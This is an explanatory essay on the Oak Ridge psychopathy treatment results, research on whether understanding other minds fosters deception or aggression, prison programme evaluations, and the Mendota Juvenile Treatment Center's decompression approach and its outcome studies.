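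### Is there a deficit to repair?

Harris and Rice later argued that psychopathy is a life strategy, not a deficit that therapy could repair. The usual evolutionary argument for this is that when nearly everyone is honest, people trust strangers, so a cheat does well and has more children. As cheats become common, people grow warier and cheating works less well. Natural selection could therefore keep a small minority of cheats in the population indefinitely, without any of them being ill.

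If the life-strategy theory is right, a psychopathic man's indifference to others is useful to him, and he doesn't want therapists to repair it. He will use any skill he picks up in therapy for the goals he already has. The theory therefore fits well with the skill explanation, except that a man whom evolution had equipped to live by manipulating people should have had less to learn about manipulation than anyone else in therapy. On its own, the theory predicts at most that therapy will have no effect, not that it will increase violence.

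One objection to the claim that treatment has nothing to work on is that psychopathic people do seem to have deficits, some of which may be reparable. Larsen cites a 2015 study in which Baskin-Sommers, Curtin and Newman gave psychopathic people training aimed at deficits such as problems with attention. The participants improved with practice, and the improvement appeared to generalise. However, improving someone's attention is very different from making him less violent.

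Harris and Rice could reply that the apparent deficit is part of the strategy, since someone who lives by exploiting people may be better off not noticing their distress. This reply is coherent, but it makes the theory much harder to test. If good performance on a test of social understanding is evidence of a skilled cheat, and poor performance is evidence of a cheat who benefits from ignoring people, neither result can count against the theory.

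Psychopathic people also don't all look like successful strategists. Poor self-control and a lack of realistic goals count towards a PCL-R score, and a man who keeps returning to prison for impulsive assaults doesn't seem to be exploiting anyone very effectively. An evolutionary theorist can answer that natural selection favors having children, so a reckless man with several children counts as a success. But then the strategy isn't mainly clever manipulation, so it no longer gives much support to the skill explanation.

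An evolved trait also doesn't have to be permanent. *Adult Criminals With Psychopathy* reports that psychopathic characteristics can change over a person's life, especially those most closely related to crime. Larsen points out that researchers also disagree about what psychopathy is. Some think it is a cognitive disability, others an emotional one, and many suspect that the diagnosis covers several conditions with different causes. A difference in reoffending between men who scored above and below 25 on a checklist can't show which of these views is right.

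### Patients who encouraged one another

The STU put antisocial men together for most of the day and gave some of them power over the rest. The men may have learned from one another that cruelty was normal, or that it earned respect.

The best-known evidence for this kind of harm comes from adolescents. *When Interventions Harm* (Dishion, McCord and Poulin, 1999) describes two randomised experiments. In one, young adolescents at high risk of delinquency who met in groups with other high-risk adolescents later smoked more, and their teachers reported more problem behaviour. The other, the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, began in Massachusetts in the 1930s and gave boys counselling and other help. Decades later, these boys had done worse than the comparison boys, and the harm was concentrated among those the programme had sent to summer camp more than once.

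Dishion and colleagues thought the cause was what they called *deviancy training*. When one boy talks about breaking rules and the others laugh, he has a reason to do it again, and the others learn that such talk gets laughs. The adult leading the group may be talking about self-control at the time, but the boys may care much more about each other's opinions than about his.

The follow-up compared the STU mainly with prison, where men also spend their days with other offenders, so peer influence could explain the rise in violence only if the programme's groups were a worse influence than a prison wing. They might have been, since staff at Oak Ridge were rarely in the room and the programme required men to talk to each other for hours, whereas a prisoner can often keep to himself. However, the adult patients may have been less easily influenced than boys of 12 or 13.

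Peer reinforcement also doesn't easily explain why the other patients improved. They may have had less power. A psychopathic patient who became a teacher could verbally attack a frightened man and win approval for his honesty, while the frightened man had no reason to imitate him. If so, the psychopathic men learned from being in charge, and the harm came more from their power than from their peers. This is a reasonable guess, but nobody has tested it.

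Skeem and colleagues write that another therapeutic community, in Saskatoon, tried to use positive peer influence under the supervision of professional staff. Putting offenders in groups therefore need not be harmful, and the absence of staff may have mattered as much as the groups.

### Anger and loss of control

Former patients have blamed the way the programme treated them. In a 2016 interview that Larsen quotes, Jim Motherall said he wasn't ready to live outside when he left Oak Ridge in 1976. He hated the people who had run the programme and said he had "lost any ability to get hold of that anger".

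Anger would explain the type of crime better than manipulation would. An angry man is more likely to hit someone than to defraud them, so anger could increase violence without increasing the number of men who reoffend. Motherall's words also suggest that he had become less able to control his anger. The programme used drugs and confrontation to break down men's defences. If those defences had helped a man restrain himself, he might have left with less self-control than he arrived with.

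But Motherall is only one man. He gave the interview 40 years later, while he was suing, and he had been violent long before he reached Oak Ridge. He also testified that the programme made men more defensive, which doesn't fit the idea that it broke their defences down.

The main objection to the anger explanation is that the programme humiliated other patients too. Anger can explain the opposite results only if the psychopathic men suffered more of the worst treatment or reacted to it more aggressively. The first is at least partly true, since staff sent them to discipline and seclusion more often. Larsen suggests that certain personality traits, rather than psychopathy as such, may have led to the extra aggression. A grandiose man might take an order to sit still on the floor for four hours as an insult and want revenge, while a depressed man might just feel worse.

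### Trust that they hadn't earned

Staff trusted and recommended psychopathic patients as readily as better-behaved ones, perhaps because some psychopathic patients performed well in therapy. Careful decisions about whom to release could explain why the other patients did better than prisoners, but failing to spot the dangerous psychopathic men would not by itself have changed the psychopathic group's rate of violence.

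Release decisions could have raised the rate of violence only if staff chose worse than at random. If a hospital had 100 psychopathic patients, 55 of whom would be violent after release, and staff picked 60 to release at random, about 33 of the 60, or 55%, would be violent. For the rate to reach 77%, staff would have to release 46 of the 55 who would be violent and only 14 of the other 45.

Staff could have chosen that badly only if the most dangerous men were usually also the most convincing. Seto and Barbaree seemed to find a similar pattern among sex offenders, but it disappeared when Barbaree checked it against better records. Trust could also have done harm by getting psychopathic men released younger or with less supervision than prisoners. These effects might explain a few percentage points of the rise, but probably not all 22.

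The misplaced trust explanation is also easy to confuse with the skill explanation, because both predict that the men with the best reports will be the most violent. But if misplaced trust was the problem, a psychopathic man could have arrived with enough charm to win over the staff and learned nothing in therapy, and more sceptical staff would have prevented some of the harm.

### More punishment and less therapy

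The remaining explanation is that psychopathic patients missed therapy because they were disciplined more. The other patients would then have improved because they received more of the useful parts of the programme.

However, getting less therapy can't by itself explain a rise. A man who got none should have done about as well as the untreated men, of whom 55% were violent again. The punishment itself must have done more harm than whatever the untreated men went through in prison.

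Punishment would also need to have had a large effect. Suppose the useful part of the programme lowers violent reoffending by 17 points, as it seemed to among the other patients, and that psychopathic men received half of it and got half the benefit. The programme should then have lowered their rate by about 8 points. Since their rate was 22 points higher, punishment would need to have added about 30 points. If the therapy did nothing for psychopathic men, punishment would need to have added only 22.

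The most plausible explanation is that staff punished psychopathic men more often than other patients, in degrading and sometimes arbitrary ways, and that this left the men angrier and less able to control themselves. This fits the rise in violence without a rise in general reoffending. It also fits the improvement among the other patients, if the therapy or simply staying out of prison helped men who avoided trouble. The link between discipline and later reoffending is consistent with this explanation too, but it doesn't show that punishment caused the reoffending.

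## Does teaching people to understand others make them more manipulative?

The Oak Ridge researchers never measured their patients' social skills, so any evidence that this kind of training teaches people to exploit others has to come from other research. Psychologists have taught young children about other minds, asked adults to imagine a competitor's point of view, and measured how well bullies and offenders understand people. Better understanding seems to make some people better at deceiving. The evidence that it makes people more harmful overall is much weaker, and very little of this research concerns violence.

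### Three-year-olds who learned to lie

To mislead someone, a child has to realise that another person can believe something false. Children typically begin to show this understanding at about four. Before that age they usually can't deceive others and need a lot of training to win a game by deception, according to Tsoi, Hamlin and colleagues (2021). South Carolina Public Radio (2015) points out that these younger children's honesty doesn't come from an overwhelming desire to be good.

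Children who understand other minds better also tend to lie more, but both abilities develop with age, so neither necessarily causes the other. In *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie* (2015), Xiao Pan Ding and colleagues tested whether teaching children to understand other minds leads them to lie. They chose 3-year-olds in China who had been unable to lie in a hide-and-seek game, where a child could win a sticker by misleading an experimenter about where it was. They randomly assigned the children to lessons about either what people think and know or physical objects.

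The children who had learned about minds began to deceive the experimenter consistently, and were still doing so more than a month later. The other children were significantly less likely to lie. Because the children were randomly assigned to their lessons, this is good evidence that understanding other minds can cause lying, and much better than any study of offenders provides.

However, the comparison children also lied more over time. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Advanced theory of mind and children’s prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood*, note that Ding and colleagues tested both groups on six consecutive days after the training, and that lying increased in both. The trained children lied more than the comparison children throughout. Children apparently learned to lie just from playing the game every day, and the training may mostly have sped up a change that was about to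 happen anyway.

Lying is a normal step in growing up. Some children tell self-serving lies at two, and Ding and colleagues call lying "an important social skill". A 3-year-old who tricks an adult in a hiding game has understood the game, and nobody would conclude that she is becoming callous.

It is also unclear exactly which lesson makes children lie. *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function* (Zhao, Shang and colleagues, 2021) tested 97 Chinese children three times, about four months apart. Children lied more later on if they already understood that people can want different things, and that someone who hasn't looked in a box doesn't know what is in it. Understanding that people can hold false beliefs, which should matter most for deception, did not predict later lying. Self-control also predicted later lying, perhaps because a child who wants to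 lie must avoid blurting out the truth.

The experiment is a poor model of therapy for psychopathic adults, who usually understand already what the 3-year-olds had to learn.

### Lies that help somebody else

Gao and colleagues ran a similar experiment with older children, but studied polite lies. They gave 9- and 10-year-olds a disappointing present and asked whether they liked it. Of 115 children, 35 already told a polite lie, so the researchers excluded them, and some others dropped out. The researchers randomly assigned 32 of the remaining 66 to four weekly lessons about stories involving misunderstanding, persuasion, bluffing and jokes. The other 34 discussed stories about physical events.

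Two weeks after the lessons, the children who had discussed the characters' thoughts were more likely to say they liked a bad present. After six months, the difference had disappeared. Each group had a different student teacher, so a difference between the teachers could explain some of the result.

In both experiments, children lied more after learning about minds, but in one they lied to win a sticker and in the other to spare someone's feelings. Gao and colleagues cite a review of earlier studies, which found that theory of mind was weakly, and about equally, related to kind and selfish lies. In *Other-Benefiting Lying Behavior in Preschool Children*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) changed the hiding game so that a lie would benefit another person. Among the 109 preschoolers they tested, those who understood false beliefs better told more of these lies.

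Children who understand other minds better may be better at lying about having cheated, but also less likely to cheat in the first place. *Interpretive Diversity Understanding, Parental Practices, and Contextual Factors* describes an earlier study in which preschoolers who did better on theory-of-mind tasks were less likely to cheat in a guessing game.

### Taking a competitor's point of view

Adults already know that other people can hold false beliefs, so experiments with adults usually ask them to use that knowledge. In *When perspective taking increases taking*, Epley, Caruso and Bazerman (2006) studied how people share a limited resource. According to Harvard Program on Negotiation's *The Darker Side of Perspective Taking*, half of the participants considered how much they could fairly take, while the other half considered what would be fair for the others and wrote down a fair amount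 for each party.

Thinking about the others made people say that a smaller share would be fair for themselves, but it also made them take more when they could choose how much to take. The researchers' related chapter, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Perspective Taking in Groups* (2006), explains why. People who imagine how others see the situation may start to expect selfishness from them, especially in a competition, and behave more selfishly in response. For example, a manager who pictures how badly another department wants the shared budget may agree that half would be fair, then claim two-thirds because she expects the other department to do the same.

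The Association for Psychological Science's *The Dark Side of Empathy* describes an experiment in which Pierce and colleagues (2013) found something similar with cheating. Participants recalled either a competitor or someone they had cooperated with, and some took that person's perspective. They then reported how many of four anagrams they had solved. Two had no solution, so anyone who reported more than two was exaggerating. Participants who had taken a competitor's perspective were more likely to exaggerate than those who had taken a cooperative partner's.

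In the anagram experiment, participants recalled a competitor and lied to the researchers about a word puzzle. The lie required no insight into the competitor and took nothing from him, so it doesn't show that understanding others makes us exploit them, though people often cite these results as evidence that it does. Pierce and colleagues think perspective-taking made participants more suspicious, and that they cheated partly to avoid being exploited.

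This differs from learning to manipulate, because a suspicious person hasn't necessarily become better at reading people, and being told to imagine someone's viewpoint may even lead to a wrong guess about it. If anything like this happened at Oak Ridge, it was probably because patients on the ward could have one another punished, and teaching empathy in a more cooperative setting might have had a better result. Pierce and colleagues regard perspective-taking in cooperative settings as a basis for generosity.

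### Does understanding serve whatever aim a person already has?

The children's lies suggest that understanding others helps people act on the motives they already have, whether kind or selfish. The skill explanation for Oak Ridge depends on the same idea.

Côté, Hideg and colleagues (2011) tested this more directly in *The Jekyll and Hyde of emotional intelligence*. They measured how much people knew about managing emotions, and traits that might determine how they used that knowledge. Their first study used a social dilemma, in which each person gains by being selfish but the group does better if everyone contributes. People who considered being moral an important part of who they were behaved more generously, and this link was stronger among those who knew more about managing emotions.

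The second study measured *Machiavellianism*, a readiness to manipulate people for one's own ends. Machiavellian people treated their colleagues worse, and again the link was stronger among those with more emotional knowledge. This is probably the best evidence for the pattern, because the researchers measured both emotional knowledge and the readiness to manipulate. But they didn't teach anyone emotional knowledge, so the people who had more of it may also have differed in other ways, such as intelligence. Mistreating a colleague is also much milder than the crimes that psychopathic offenders commit.

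If the pattern held generally, skilled manipulators should be easy to find among children who bully. In 1999, Sutton and colleagues proposed that many bullies are unusually good at reading people, contrary to the popular picture of the bully as strong but stupid. This skill would help them spread a rumour or turn a group against one child, and bullying might also give them practice at it.

*A Meta-Analytic Review on the Social–Emotional Intelligence Correlates* (Imuta, Song and colleagues, 2022) pooled 128 studies of 187,454 children and adolescents. Bullying was unrelated to theory of mind. Bullies and the children who joined in had somewhat less cognitive and affective empathy, with correlations between −.11 and −.22. Children who defended victims scored higher on every measure, with correlations between .18 and .32.

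The typical bully is no better than other children at working out what people think, and cares less about how they feel. This fits the view that aims matter more than skill. A few bullies may still use a talent for reading people to do harm, since an average of zero could include such a group. But the results for defenders offer some reassurance to parents who worry that lessons about other people's feelings will produce bullies.

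Bullies scored lower on cognitive empathy but not on theory of mind. The two largely overlap, but the results may differ because researchers usually measure empathy with questionnaires and theory of mind with tasks. A bully may be able to tell what his victim feels when a psychologist asks, and still report on a questionnaire that he doesn't think about it much.

Adult offenders also seem to understand other people less well than non-offenders do, so they don't appear to be skilled manipulators. *The relation between empathy and offending* (2014) combined 38 studies with 6,631 participants. Offenders scored lower than other people on both kinds of empathy, and the gap was larger for cognitive empathy (0.43 of a standard deviation) than for affective empathy (0.19). If scores follow a bell curve, the average offender was worse at understanding others than about two-thirds of non-offenders,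 and shared others' feelings less than about 58% of non-offenders did. Winter and colleagues had found the reverse pattern in their violent men. The type of test affected the results, so neither comparison is very secure.

Those averages still mix people with different aims. A better test is whether understanding others makes psychopathic people in particular do more harm. *Youth psychopathic traits and delinquent behavior among adolescents* (2026) tested this in adolescents in Saudi detention centres and found the opposite. Psychopathic traits were linked to more delinquency, but the link was strongest among those with low cognitive empathy and much weaker among those with high. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007).

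The result contradicts what Côté, Hideg and colleagues found in offices, although both could be right. Knowing how to handle emotions may help someone undermine a colleague, but it is little use to a teenager who steals a car or starts a fight. He might even avoid a fight by realising sooner that the other boy is frightened. The Saudi researchers measured empathy with a questionnaire, so the adolescents who scored high may simply have been more interested in other people. At the very least, the pattern doesn't always hold. Understanding others may hold some people with bad aims back, even if it helps some do harm.

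### Does empathy restrain aggression?

If understanding can be misused, teaching people to share others' feelings might seem safer. Many treatments for aggressive offenders assume that empathy holds people back from violence. Vachon, Lynam and Johnson (2014) tested this assumption in *The (non)relation between empathy and aggression* by combining 106 results from adults in the community, students and offenders.

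The overall correlation between empathy and aggression was only −.11 (−.20 for verbal, −.12 for physical and −.09 for sexual aggression), so an empathy score predicts who is aggressive only slightly better than chance. If people were split at the median on both measures, a correlation of −.11 would put about 54% of the less empathic half in the more aggressive half, compared with 46% of the more empathic half.

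Most of these studies asked people to rate their own empathy, using only a few questionnaires. People can misjudge their own empathy, and such errors weaken a correlation. *Is There Really a Relationship Between Empathy and Aggression?* tried to avoid this problem by recording facial muscle activity, sweating and heart rate while people looked at pictures of social scenes. It found no significant difference between 30 aggressive and 30 non-aggressive people. A study of that size could easily miss a modest difference, but it should have detected a large one.

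A weak correlation also doesn't prove that raising someone's empathy is useless. Most people in these studies probably had enough empathy to put them off hurting anybody, and differences above that level may not matter. A man with almost none might still behave better if he had some, though whether therapy can give it to him is a separate question.

Caring about one person can also be a reason to hurt another. PsyPost describes an experiment in which participants decided how much hot sauce to assign to a stranger's competitor. Participants who were encouraged to feel empathy for the stranger assigned more, but only if they had heard that the stranger was distressed. They were taking sides and hadn't necessarily become crueller. Gang members who avenge a friend may do so partly because they feel his pain.

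Affective empathy is therefore a less reliable sign of kindness than it sounds, and people with cognitive empathy aren't always cold. Volk, Brazil and Dane report on the website of SPSP, a society of social psychologists, that people who considered themselves good at understanding others were more helpful, even after allowing for other kinds of empathy. Sharing other people's feelings was not independently linked to being more helpful or less aggressive.

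### Victim empathy in English and Welsh prisons

The laboratory studies measured behaviour involving stickers, inflated anagram scores and portions of hot sauce, which is very different from violent crime. Harmful acts in a laboratory are easy and have no serious consequences, whereas a man who assaults someone may injure them badly and spend years in prison. Prison programmes provide evidence about real offences, but researchers know much less about what the men learned than they would in a laboratory study.

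England and Wales introduced the Core Sex Offender Treatment Programme in 1992. Groups of eight men met for about 180 hours. They challenged the thoughts that had led to their offences, gave an account of the offence that agreed with the victim's statement, and did exercises meant to increase their empathy for victims.

In *Impact evaluation of the prison-based Core Sex Offender Treatment Programme* (Ministry of Justice, 2017), Mews, Di Bella and Purver compared 2,562 men who had started the programme with 13,219 sex offenders who hadn't, matching the groups on 87 factors. They counted new offences in police records over an average of 8.2 years. The table gives their main result and some narrower comparisons.

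| Men and new offence | Treated | Matched untreated | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All men, any sexual offence | 10.0% | 8.0% | +2.0 |
| All men, indecent images of children | 4.4% | 2.9% | +1.6 |
| Men imprisoned for serious sexual offences against adults, any sexual offence | 10.8% | 7.0% | +3.8 |
| Men who also began an extended programme, any sexual offence | 17.5% | 10.0% | +7.5 |

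(The second difference doesn't match its row exactly because of rounding.) A two-point gap means about 50 extra reoffenders among the treated men. The 95% interval, which accounts only for chance, is roughly 0.7 to 3.3 points, so the groups' reoffending rates probably did differ. The gap was 0.2 points after two years and grew to about 2 points after seven.

Treatment may not have caused that difference. The records contained no proper measure of deviant sexual interests, which may be the best predictor of sexual reoffending. Managers considered signs of sadistic or paedophilic interests when deciding which men to treat first, so the programme may well have received more of the most dangerous men. They also looked for men motivated to change, which should have made the treated group look better.

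Mews and colleagues calculated how strong a hidden difference would have to be for the main result to stop being statistically significant. If a third of the treated men were highly deviant, it would be enough for deviant men to have a 20.3% chance of starting the programme, compared with 14.7% for other men, and a 9.6% chance of reoffending, compared with 6.7%. Those gaps aren't very large, and I would not be surprised if they existed.

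The lack of benefit is harder to explain away. A true fall of two points would fit the results only if the deviant men had been about twice as likely both to start the programme and to reoffend. The researchers concluded that the programme either did not reduce sexual reoffending or had an effect they failed to detect, and warned that they could not definitively rule out a benefit. The Prison Reform Trust cautioned in *PRT comment* (2017) that the result did not mean the courses had made a whole group of people more dangerous, since most of them had no new sexual conviction.

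Even if the programme did harm, victim empathy was only one part of it, and every man received the other parts too. Mews and colleagues suggest that hearing other offenders' stories may have made a man's own behaviour seem normal, or that men may have shared contacts and sources. They also mention that manipulative men may have volunteered in the hope of earlier release. Much of the extra reoffending involved indecent images of children, which a man can download without winning anyone's trust. That fits the first two suggestions better than the idea that the programme taught men to exploit people.

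The prison service had by then phased out victim-empathy exercises in the programme. It did so because research on what predicts sexual reoffending had cast doubt on whether the exercises addressed the right problem, not because it feared they would make men manipulative.

Another prison programme, the Thinking Skills Programme, had a slightly better result. It takes about 38 hours and covers problem solving, self-control and relationships, and it tries to teach men to consider other people's perspectives. Brinn, Preston and colleagues (2023), in *An impact evaluation of the prison-based Thinking Skills Programme (TSP) on reoffending*, compared 18,555 men who had taken part with a much larger matched group who hadn't. Within two years of release, 46.5% of the participants had reoffended, compared with 48.2% of the others. The participants also committed fewer new offences on average (1.75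 against 2.00).

This fall of 1.7 points is about as large as the rise among the sex offenders, and hidden differences between the groups could explain either change equally well. Anyone who attributes the rise to victim empathy would also have to attribute the fall to perspective-taking, although it was only a small part of the course. Neither evaluation reported separate results for psychopathic men.

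## What did Mendota do differently, and did it reduce violence?

The most encouraging results for offenders with strong psychopathic traits come from the Mendota Juvenile Treatment Center, a small locked unit for teenage boys in Madison, Wisconsin. Boys who completed treatment there were later charged with violent offences about half as often as similar boys who went back to ordinary youth prisons. The treatment probably explains some of this difference, but the centre's own staff led the evaluations, and nobody seems to have repeated them anywhere else.

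### The boys nobody else could manage

In the early 1990s, Wisconsin's youth institutions were sending aggressive, mentally ill boys to the state psychiatric hospital in Madison, where they attacked other patients. Gregory Van Rybroek, the hospital's clinical director, proposed a separate secure unit. According to Psychotherapy Networker's *Sympathy For The Devil* (2013), legislators agreed and, to his surprise, put the health department in charge instead of the prison authorities. The unit opened on the hospital's grounds in 1995. In 2019 it held 29 boys, according to Isthmus' *Mendota Juvenile Treatment Center Expansion Public Meeting* (2019).

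Institutions send boys to Mendota after ordinary rehabilitation has failed. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's register of evaluated programmes, describes them as effectively "expelled" from it. They are 12 to 17 years old, and about half have killed or seriously injured someone. Tyler, one of the first, had snatched a purse from a 78-year-old woman, who fell, broke her hip and died within the month. At the ordinary institution, he fought other boys, threatened to kill his uncle and hid a list of explosive materials in his cell.

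Tyler scored high on the youth version of the PCL-R, which also has a maximum score of 40. At many institutions, that might have counted against treating him.

The centre employs one psychologist, one social worker and a half-time psychiatrist for every 20 boys, whereas ordinary youth prisons had about one psychologist for every 75 boys and one social worker for every 40. Each boy has his own room in a unit of about 15, while the ordinary prisons kept about 50 boys together, two to a room. A psychiatric nurse manager runs the centre day to day. All this costs roughly twice as much as normal youth detention.

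Mendota is still a prison. When a reporter from Psychotherapy Networker visited, the rooms were cells with steel doors and a mattress on the floor. She saw a boy put his arms through a hatch so staff could handcuff him before he left the shower. Most of the boys took at least one psychiatric drug.

### How punishment can produce more defiance

Van Rybroek and his colleague Michael Caldwell, a psychologist, call their method *decompression*, after a diver's slow, safe ascent to the surface. It started with adults, and in 1988 Van Rybroek, Craig Monroe and Gary J. Maier described an early version for aggressive hospital patients in a paper. Maier is probably the psychiatrist of the same name who helped run the Oak Ridge programme.

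The theory behind decompression draws on the criminologist Lawrence Sherman, who argued in 1993 that punishment sometimes provokes the behaviour it is meant to stop. For example, a boy breaks a rule and loses his recreation time. He thinks this is unfair and swears at the guard, who locks him in his cell. He floods the cell and is locked in for another week. He has now lost nearly everything the institution could take away, so the next threat doesn't frighten him. He also hardly sees anyone except the people who punish him, and he no longer cares what they think of him.

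Each step makes sense to the person who takes it. A guard has to respond to a flooded cell, and a boy with nothing to lose can at least keep his pride by resisting. But after enough of these exchanges, the boy does little except resist, a state Van Rybroek and Caldwell call "compressed". Therapy is then almost useless to him, because he treats the therapist as another opponent.

To interrupt the cycle, staff at Mendota stay in contact with a boy when he behaves badly. After an outburst he gets both tighter security and more therapy. Slides from the Mendota Juvenile Treatment Center recommend adding a second system alongside the usual sanctions that offers the boy a better deal. Staff then use sanctions mainly to keep people safe and try not to use them as repeated punishment.

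Van Rybroek told the reporter about an adult patient who had lost a leg. The man screamed and threw things at anyone who came in, and he dug his fingers into the wound. Van Rybroek began by standing silently in the doorway. Later he read the man the sports pages from there, and over several weeks he moved closer until he was sitting beside the bed. Eventually the patient picked up his crutches and went out to talk to people. One success proves little, but it shows how slow the method can be.

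### Privileges that depend on yesterday

The centre's clinical director, David McCormick, designed the Today-Tomorrow Program to give the boys a reason to behave. Staff rate each boy's behaviour twice a day and use the ratings to set his privileges for the next day, such as half an hour of video games or a satellite radio in his cell. McCormick also puts stickers on the boys' charts, and says even big teenagers love them.

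A penalty under this system usually lasts one day, so a boy who misbehaves on Tuesday can start earning privileges again on Wednesday. The disciplinary programme at Oak Ridge required fourteen perfect days in a row before a patient could leave. Suppose someone behaves well on 80% of days, and each day is independent of the last. His chance of getting through any given fourteen days without a slip is about 4% (0.8^14), and he would need 109 days on average to manage it. At Mendota, he would earn privileges on four days out of five from the start.

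Quick rewards may suit these boys for another reason. Chinchilla and colleagues cite evidence that young people with conduct problems and callous traits respond to rewards and warmth, but respond less to punishment than other difficult young people do. Joseph Newman, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin, thinks psychopathic people concentrate so hard on an immediate reward that they miss everything else, including another person's distress. If he's right, the chance to play video games tomorrow can hold a boy's attention when a distant release date can't.

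Staff also have some discretion over serious offences. The reporter watched a supervisor, Michael Morrison, deal with a 14-year-old she calls Brandon, who had threatened from behind his cell door to beat and kill another boy. It was Brandon's third serious offence in two months, and the state's rules called for six days of "security" status, which means staying in his cell for all but two hours a day and wearing shackles outside it. Morrison sat down beside him and handed him a written account of the incident. Brandon first denied making the threat, then admitted it, and Morrison thanked him for his honesty. Morrison asked what he would do when he next saw the other boy, and cut the six days to three.

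Boys who have calmed down move on to more conventional treatment. The National Gang Center's *Mendota Juvenile Treatment Center* describes the programme as combining decompression with Aggression Replacement Training, an established course for aggressive young people. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Mendota Juvenile Treatment Center* also lists brief family therapy and help with going home. According to Penn State's guide to such programmes, the centre also helps boys to "understand interpersonal processes" and acquire social skills. So Mendota taught psychopathic boys something about other people, but it doesn't seem to have expected that alone to change them.

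### Five weeks with an invented boy

Suppose a 15-year-old called Devon arrives at Mendota after ten weeks in a segregation cell at an ordinary institution. The guards had put him in the cell for fighting, and each time he was nearly due to get out, he threatened a guard and they extended his stay.

On his second day at Mendota, he throws his lunch at a staff member and goes on security status. A psychologist comes to his door anyway and talks about football for five minutes. He tells her to get lost. She comes back the next two mornings.

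Once he is off security, he gets a bad rating one morning for swearing at a teacher and a good one that afternoon for handing back his tray without comment. Those ratings earn him only a small privilege, a radio the next day. He likes the radio and behaves tolerably for two days, mainly to keep it, and then gets to play video games.

In the third week another boy insults Devon's mother, and Devon says he will kill him. Staff watch Devon more closely and take away the radio and the games the next day. Someone also sits down with him that afternoon to ask what happened. At Mendota he gets the radio back by the end of the week, whereas the old institution would have put him in segregation for another month.

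By the fifth week he has had nine good days out of ten. He still thinks most of the staff are idiots, and he may be behaving well only for the video games. But he has stopped fighting the staff all day, and he will now sit through a session about what he was thinking before he hit somebody. Van Rybroek and Caldwell would expect therapy to start helping at about this point.

### Fewer charges of violence

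In 2001, Caldwell and Van Rybroek published a pilot study of thirty boys who had come to the centre because they were very disruptive. Ten received decompression treatment. Another ten, matched to them on background, behaviour and personality, received ordinary mental health treatment, and ten more were only assessed and then received the usual services of a youth prison. Within two years, one of the decompression boys had reoffended, compared with two in ordinary treatment and seven of those who were only assessed.

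The gap between one in ten and seven in ten is unlikely to be chance, even in groups this small. But the two treated groups differed by only one boy. The pilot is therefore some evidence that treatment helped, but almost no evidence that decompression worked better than other treatment.

Caldwell and Van Rybroek's next study, in 2005, was much larger. It compared 101 boys who had stayed at Mendota until staff recommended their release with 147 who had come briefly for assessment or stabilisation before returning to an ordinary institution. Over an average of about four and a half years, public court records showed new charges for violence against about 23% of the treated boys and 44% of the others. The 95% confidence interval for that 21-point difference, which accounts only for chance, is roughly 10 to 32 points.

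Treated boys also went longer before a first felony charge, but not before a first charge for a misdemeanour, the less serious class of American offence. The Mendota Juvenile Treatment Center slides list 16 homicides in the comparison group and none among the treated boys. If 16 different boys were responsible, they would almost never all fall in the same group by chance. But one boy may have killed several people, which would make the difference weaker evidence for the treatment. The comparison group in the slides also has 139 boys rather than 147, with no reason given.

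The study most relevant to psychopathy came a year later. Caldwell, Skeem and colleagues (2006), in *Treatment Response of Adolescent Offenders With Psychopathy Features*, compared 56 boys treated at Mendota with 85 who received the usual services elsewhere. All scored high on the youth checklist, averaging above 27. Within two years of release, the comparison boys were more than twice as likely to have reoffended violently, but general reoffending hardly differed. With groups of this size, chance alone could shift the measured difference by about 15 percentage points either way, so the true benefit could be considerably smaller or larger.

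This is nearly the reverse of the Oak Ridge result, where treatment seemed to raise violence among psychopathic men while general reoffending stayed the same. Caldwell and colleagues suggested that nonviolent crime depends more on a young person's circumstances and less on his personality. Another possibility is that both programmes mostly affected how easily people lost their tempers, which may have little to do with crimes such as car theft.

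### A return of seven dollars for one

*Are Violent Delinquents Worth Treating?* (Caldwell, Vitacco and Van Rybroek, 2006) compared 101 boys treated at Mendota with 101 matched boys from an ordinary institution, and followed them for between 14 and 92 months. It counted the costs of custody and treatment, and of arresting, prosecuting and defending the boys for later offences. Treatment at Mendota produced a net saving of $43,375 per boy in 2001 dollars.

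The National Gang Center reports a return of $7.18 for every extra dollar spent. Together, the two figures imply that treatment added about $7,000 to the cost of a boy's custody and saved about $50,000 later. Although the daily rate was twice as high, the total extra cost was low because treated boys behaved better and got out earlier.

The centre makes the same point in its slides with a graph showing $10,000 invested in Mendota growing to $71,800, while $10,000 in the stock market grows to $19,152. This comparison assumes that treatment caused the whole difference in crime. If half the difference came from how staff sorted the boys, the saving on later crime would be about $25,000. That is still more than three times the extra cost, so the programme could save money even if its effect on crime was much smaller than the graph assumes.

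Three papers with favourable results also draw largely on the same boys, from the centre's first few years, so the savings are not separate evidence that treatment works. The 101 treated boys in the savings analysis were evidently the same 101 as in the 2005 study, and many of the 141 high scorers were probably in that study too.

### Were the two groups alike?

The boys were not randomly assigned to Mendota or the comparison group. CrimeSolutions reports that staff at the ordinary institutions decided which boys to take back, choosing those they thought ordinary services could help. The comparison boys may therefore have been easier to manage from the start, in which case the studies would understate Mendota's benefit.

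A second kind of sorting would make Mendota look more effective than it was. The treated group in the 2005 study consisted of boys who stayed until staff recommended their release. If some boys were sent back early because they were not making progress, the treated group lost the boys most likely to reoffend. About 88 of the 248 boys faced a violence charge. If treatment had no effect and both groups were equally likely to reoffend at the outset, about 36 of those 88 should have been in the treated group, but only about 23 were. Sorting alone could explain the result if it kept about 13 future violent offenders out of the treated group. That would be a lot, but it is possible because staff knew the boys well.

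Caldwell and colleagues tried to correct for sorting with a propensity score, as Skeem and colleagues had done for the civil patients. They based the score on facts such as a boy's age at first arrest, symptoms of conduct disorder and earlier charges for crimes against people. The benefit remained after this adjustment, but the score can't account for what staff noticed on the ward and didn't record, such as whether a boy had begun to listen.

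Race was the one background characteristic on which the groups clearly differed. In the 2006 study, 72% of the comparison boys were African American, compared with 41% of the treated boys. CrimeSolutions reports the reverse for the 2005 study, with 59% in the treated group and 37% in the comparison group, but it probably swapped the groups, since switching them brings the figures much closer to its own total for the sample. The comparison group therefore probably had a higher proportion of Black boys in both studies. Caldwell and colleagues counted charges, so if police and prosecutors were more likely to charge a Black teenager for the same fight, that would explain some of the apparent benefit, though probably not a doubling.

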